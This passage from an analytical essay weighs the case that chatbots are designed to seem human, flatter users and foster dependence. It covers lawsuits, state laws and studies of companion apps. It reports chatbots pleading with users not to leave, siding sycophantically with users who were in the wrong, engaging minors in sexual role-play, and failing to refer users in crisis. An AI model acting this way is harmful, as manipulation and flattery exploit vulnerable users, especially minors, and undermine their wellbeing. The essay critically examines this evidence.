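A default setting leaves adults free to choose a warmer chatbot, but someone who came for help with chemistry would not get one that acts like a friend unless they asked for it. "Humanlike" needs a narrow definition for this to work, because any chatbot that answers in ordinary sentences will seem somewhat human.

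Usage limits have a clear advantage over better detection because they work even when the system fails to detect a problem. But a four-hour limit applies equally to a student finishing a project and one who has stopped talking to friends.

OpenAI's measures partly match what Carlton proposes. When the eight states sued, its spokesperson pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The company also estimates users' ages from signals such as account age and times of activity, and gives those it takes for minors a more restricted version. These measures come closer to Carlton's proposals for users under 18 than for adults, since a user can ignore a break reminder. The states are asking courts to order further changes to ChatGPT.

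CHT supports the AI LEAD Act, a federal liability bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. CHT's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* praises the bill for placing responsibility on AI companies themselves. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that also backs the bill, says it would cover products that are unreasonably dangerous "when used in a foreseeable manner". Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue, and companies could not cap damages in advance.

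Such a law would undercut much of OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use, because the main question would be whether the company could have foreseen how someone used the product. It would also reduce the variation between states that Carlton had warned about during the Garcia case. A family would still have to prove causation. Lawsuits are also slow, and CHT itself says they should not replace legislation.

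### Chatbot laws and the case for parental controls

State legislatures have moved faster than the courts. JCOTS counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and says that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Ten of the enacted bills have specific provisions for minors. A White House executive order had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says this led several states to focus on minors.

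Referral to human help is the most widely enacted of Carlton's proposals. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services, and to report each year how often they made such referrals. Eight other states, including New York and Washington, take similar approaches. Fewer laws address what keeps people talking to chatbots, though Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits unpredictably timed rewards that encourage use.

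The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, thinks many of these bills go too far. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes bans for minors, age checks for every user and legal time limits. It mainly argues that children and families differ, so a feature that harms one child may help another, and parents can tell which better than legislators can. It also objects that strict age checks would require adults to reveal their identity to use an ordinary service, and that a vague legal duty to prevent harm may lead companies to protect themselves by blocking useful conversations about mental health, in a country where 122 million people live in areas short of mental health professionals.

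Instead of these measures, ITIF wants parents to be able to mark a device as a child's, so that apps and websites with age-restricted material can recognize an underage user. It also wants controls that let parents set time limits, turn off rewards and restrict sycophantic language. It supports the crisis referral rules. ITIF thus accepts that several of the features Carlton criticizes can harm some children, and disagrees with her mainly about who should turn them off.

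The Raine case shows a weakness in ITIF's answer. Parental controls protect a child only if a parent sees a reason to use them, and few parents would think to restrict the emotional tone of a homework tool. Carlton's defaults would cover children whose parents set no controls. They would also cover adults, whom JCOTS includes among those harmed.

ITIF also objects that many bills don't distinguish companion chatbots from general-purpose ones, so rules against emotional attachment also cover retail and customer service bots. Exempting shopping assistants would solve much of that problem and do little to weaken Carlton's argument, but exempting every chatbot sold as general-purpose would exclude ChatGPT, the product Adam used.

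## Studies and criticism that test the argument, 2025 and 2026

No court has weighed the evidence in either lawsuit, so the best tests of Carlton's argument come from research. She argues that companies design chatbots to seem human, flatter users and keep them engaged, that this design makes people use chatbots more or depend on them, and that the dependence harms people, especially minors. A study can support one of these three claims without bearing on the others.

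In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) describe a similar chain in more detail, from causes such as commercial incentives, through traits such as a chatbot's apparent fear of abandonment, to harms such as weaker human relationships. They treat the links as hypotheses for others to test, and they took traits from science fiction as well as from real incidents. They define harm by comparing a user's life with what it would have been without the chatbot, and with what it would have been with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison matters most for Carlton's argument because she objects to how companies build chatbots.

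### Whether the products have these features

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They held 200 conversations on each of six apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, such as protesting that it was too soon, claiming to be hurt or hinting at something left to say. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

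This strongly supports Carlton's description of the products. The researchers tested apps that the public uses, and the pleas appeared after only a few messages, so a long affectionate history cannot explain them. Flourish shows that a company can offer a companion that doesn't make such pleas. But the audit does not show that the other companies intended their characters to make them. A model that imitates fiction may do so unprompted, as with the invented dinner.

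Sycophancy is common in general-purpose models too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Companies have since replaced many of the models, so the figures describe 2025 products better than current ones.

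Much of the evidence on how chatbots treat minors comes from testers who pose as teenagers. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for families, published tests of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika run with Stanford researchers. The testers obtained sexual role-play and dangerous advice, and the group advised against companion apps for anyone under 18. According to JCOTS, the group also rates the chatbots of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI "high risk" or "unacceptable risk", despite the safeguards these companies have added. Jain's informal tests had no such independent support. But Common Sense Media also campaigns for restrictions, and tests designed to find failures don't measure how often ordinary teenagers would encounter them.

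The study of adolescent emergencies that JCOTS cites compared products more systematically, simulating the emergencies on 15 companion chatbots and 10 general-purpose ones. The general-purpose chatbots gave specific referrals for help 73.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the companions. All of the general-purpose chatbots had an explicit policy on self-harm content, but fewer than half of the companions did. Such large gaps between products suggest that companies could prevent many of the failures.

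The clearest evidence about a company's own decisions concerns Meta. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. In August, Reuters reported on Meta's internal chatbot rules, which, as Knox and colleagues note, explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. The written rules are better evidence of what the company was prepared to accept than a bad reply provoked by a tester. They do not show that Meta set out to make children dependent.

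### Whether the features increase use or dependence

De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They randomly varied the chatbot's reply. After an ordinary goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary one, and because the assignment was random, the replies caused the difference.

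The reply most like the pleas Carlton described at Character.AI was among the least effective. When the chatbot begged users not to leave because it existed only for them, they sent an average of 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. In another experiment in the series, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so they may hurt a company that wants to keep users for years. But the participants were paid and had just started using the chatbot, and someone who has confided in a character for months may find a plea much harder to ignore.

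Flattery has a clearer commercial advantage. Cheng and colleagues asked 800 adults to discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. People whose chatbot approved of their conduct rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, and they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. The thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's withdrawn update showed only that people liked a reply. This study goes further by asking whether people would return, but the researchers did not track whether anyone did.

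The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery. The researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would want to return to such a chatbot, and one that weighed both sides might have done as well as the flattering one. In a related experiment with 804 people, the researchers also varied the tone of written replies, and a warm, friendly style did not change how people judged the conflict. The harm in that experiment came from the approval, which suggests that a company could reduce flattery and keep some of the warmth.

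Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, tested humanlike design over a longer period in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. This supports Carlton's claim that humanlike features increase use.

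By contrast, people who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. The researchers concluded that a more humanlike design does not necessarily make outcomes worse, which is the most direct experimental challenge to Carlton's argument. But part of her concern is that such design makes people talk longer, and a comparison at equal amounts of use would miss any harm the engaging voice causes that way. The text version was also humanlike in one respect, since its replies showed empathy more often than those of either voice.

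### Whether dependence harms people

On average, participants in the four-week trial were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialized less. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on the same participants, reports the same pattern. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but they had chosen how long to talk, so their loneliness may have come first. Use in the trial was also mostly light, averaging 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, while CHT says Adam Raine reached four hours.

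*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer than the other studies did. It surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with less time spent with others and lower well-being. This fits Stein's idea that the danger is a growing preference for the chatbot over people. Of the 331 people still using chatbots, 217 described them as a form of companionship, up from 173 at the start, which also fits Carlton's account of gradual attachment.

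The effects were small, however. Heavier use at the start had no direct link to well-being a year later, and the indirect link through continued use was only 0.02 or 0.03 on a standardized scale. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced time with friends or made up for a lack of it. The heaviest users, who are the most relevant to Carlton's argument, were also the least likely to answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they still know the least about these users.

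A quarter of those who did answer had stopped using the app. People who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to have continued than anyone else. This is some evidence against the "race to intimacy" argument, which holds that attachment keeps customers, although Character.AI changed during the study and may have lost users for other reasons.

An experiment that JCOTS describes comes closer to showing that a design feature damages relationships. Researchers assigned about 3,000 people to different chatbots and found that uncritical affirmation made later contact with humans feel like more effort. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social lives. This dissatisfaction is much less serious than a psychiatric crisis, but it is a harm that the experiment traces to the chatbot's design.

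Companions also help some people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a randomly chosen peer worked better than texting a companion, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. College students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students without it. These benefits may fade. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions in which symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

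### Minors and long-term effects

The experiments by Cheng, De Freitas and Fang and the year-long survey all studied adults, while Carlton's strongest claims concern minors. The adult results can't simply be applied to teenagers. In the four-week trial, older participants were somewhat more prone to dependence than younger ones, but this doesn't show that a 14-year-old would be less prone than an adult.

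Much of the research on teenagers relies on self-reports. In a survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users said they had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, but nearly 40% said they had applied social skills from the chatbot in real life. The survey may have counted general-purpose chatbots as companions. In a Pew survey, only 9% of teenagers reported using Character.AI.

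Other researchers analyzed 318 Reddit posts by people who identified themselves as teenage Character.AI users. According to JCOTS, many first looked for support or creative play, then lost sleep, fell behind at school and felt unable to stop. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) found similar themes, including compulsive use and characters that took the place of people, in an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users. Both studies show what dependence feels like to those who report it, but they can't show how common it is, because people with intense experiences are more likely to post about them or answer a survey, and nobody checked the answers.

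JCOTS accepts that evidence on minors is limited and that little research links design features to harm across a population. It bases its argument that minors face greater risk partly on what is generally known about child development, such as minors' weaker impulse control. It recommends legislation anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies hold most of the data that researchers need.

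The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) is more reserved. It says that much of what people know comes from short studies or company disclosures, and it suggests that Congress fund studies lasting more than a year. Its summary slightly overstates the evidence by presenting a cycle of loneliness and heavier use, and the addictiveness of chatbots, as findings of the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. Both passages come from the introduction to the trial's paper, which describes earlier research on social media and other technology.

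### Rare cases

Critics can reply that a few terrible cases are weak evidence about products that hundreds of millions of people use safely. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

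The number does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because in a group that large, many people will be suicidal in any week for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. But with so many people at risk, much depends on how the chatbot responds. In a study summarized by JCOTS, researchers examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported severe psychological harm from chatbots. When these users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots tried to talk them out of self-harm only 56.4% of the time. These users are far from typical, so nobody can apply that rate to the 1.2 million.

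The rarity of harm is also a weak answer to a claim about design, since a faulty airbag is defective even if it injures very few drivers. To assess companion chatbots, the rate of distress among teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours would be more useful than the share of all ChatGPT users in distress, because most people use ChatGPT for things other than companionship. OpenAI's figures do not include that rate.

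### Lonely users and real benefits

A more serious objection is that lonely or distressed people seek out chatbots, which would make heavy use more a sign of trouble than a cause of it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research finding that people with fewer offline friends were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company. The objection greatly weakens the evidence from surveys. It weakens the findings of Zhang and colleagues less, because they accounted for how people felt at the start. It does not apply to the experiments, in which people were randomly assigned to get the flattering reply or the manipulative goodbye.

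Even where the objection holds, a company whose product attracts vulnerable people has more reason to be careful with pleas and flattery. Causation may also run in both directions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the effects vary with age, attachment style and pattern of use, so the same chatbot could comfort one lonely person and isolate another.

The benefits are a harder problem for Carlton, because rules that make chatbots colder could reduce them for people who have little other company. Her best reply is that the benefits don't seem to require the worst features. Companions relieve loneliness largely by making people feel heard, according to the research reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, and in the goodbye experiment people stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. A company could drop the guilt-inducing goodbyes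 and users would lose almost nothing. Flattery is harder to remove without reducing the benefits, since being agreed with is probably part of feeling heard.

### The charge of moral panic

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said in August 2025 that concern about "AI psychosis" resembled the "moral panic" over social media, and that the cases reflected problems people already had. He was talking about delusions, but his criticism also applies to Carlton, because CHT based its argument on its account of social media. Research on social media gives Sacks some support. A 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies, which JCOTS cites, found only a small negative correlation between technology use and teenagers' well-being, and much of the underlying research was poor.

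JCOTS draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Governments have regulated other unsafe products because of documented harm to individuals, and waiting for conclusive research on social media let companies carry on for years. This is a sound reason to act before the science is complete, but it can justify almost any restriction unless the restriction's drawbacks are weighed too. Keeping all teenagers off companion chatbots would take away something that many of them say helps, so it needs better evidence than anyone has yet produced, and much more than is needed to stop a chatbot from begging a 14-year-old to stay in a conversation.
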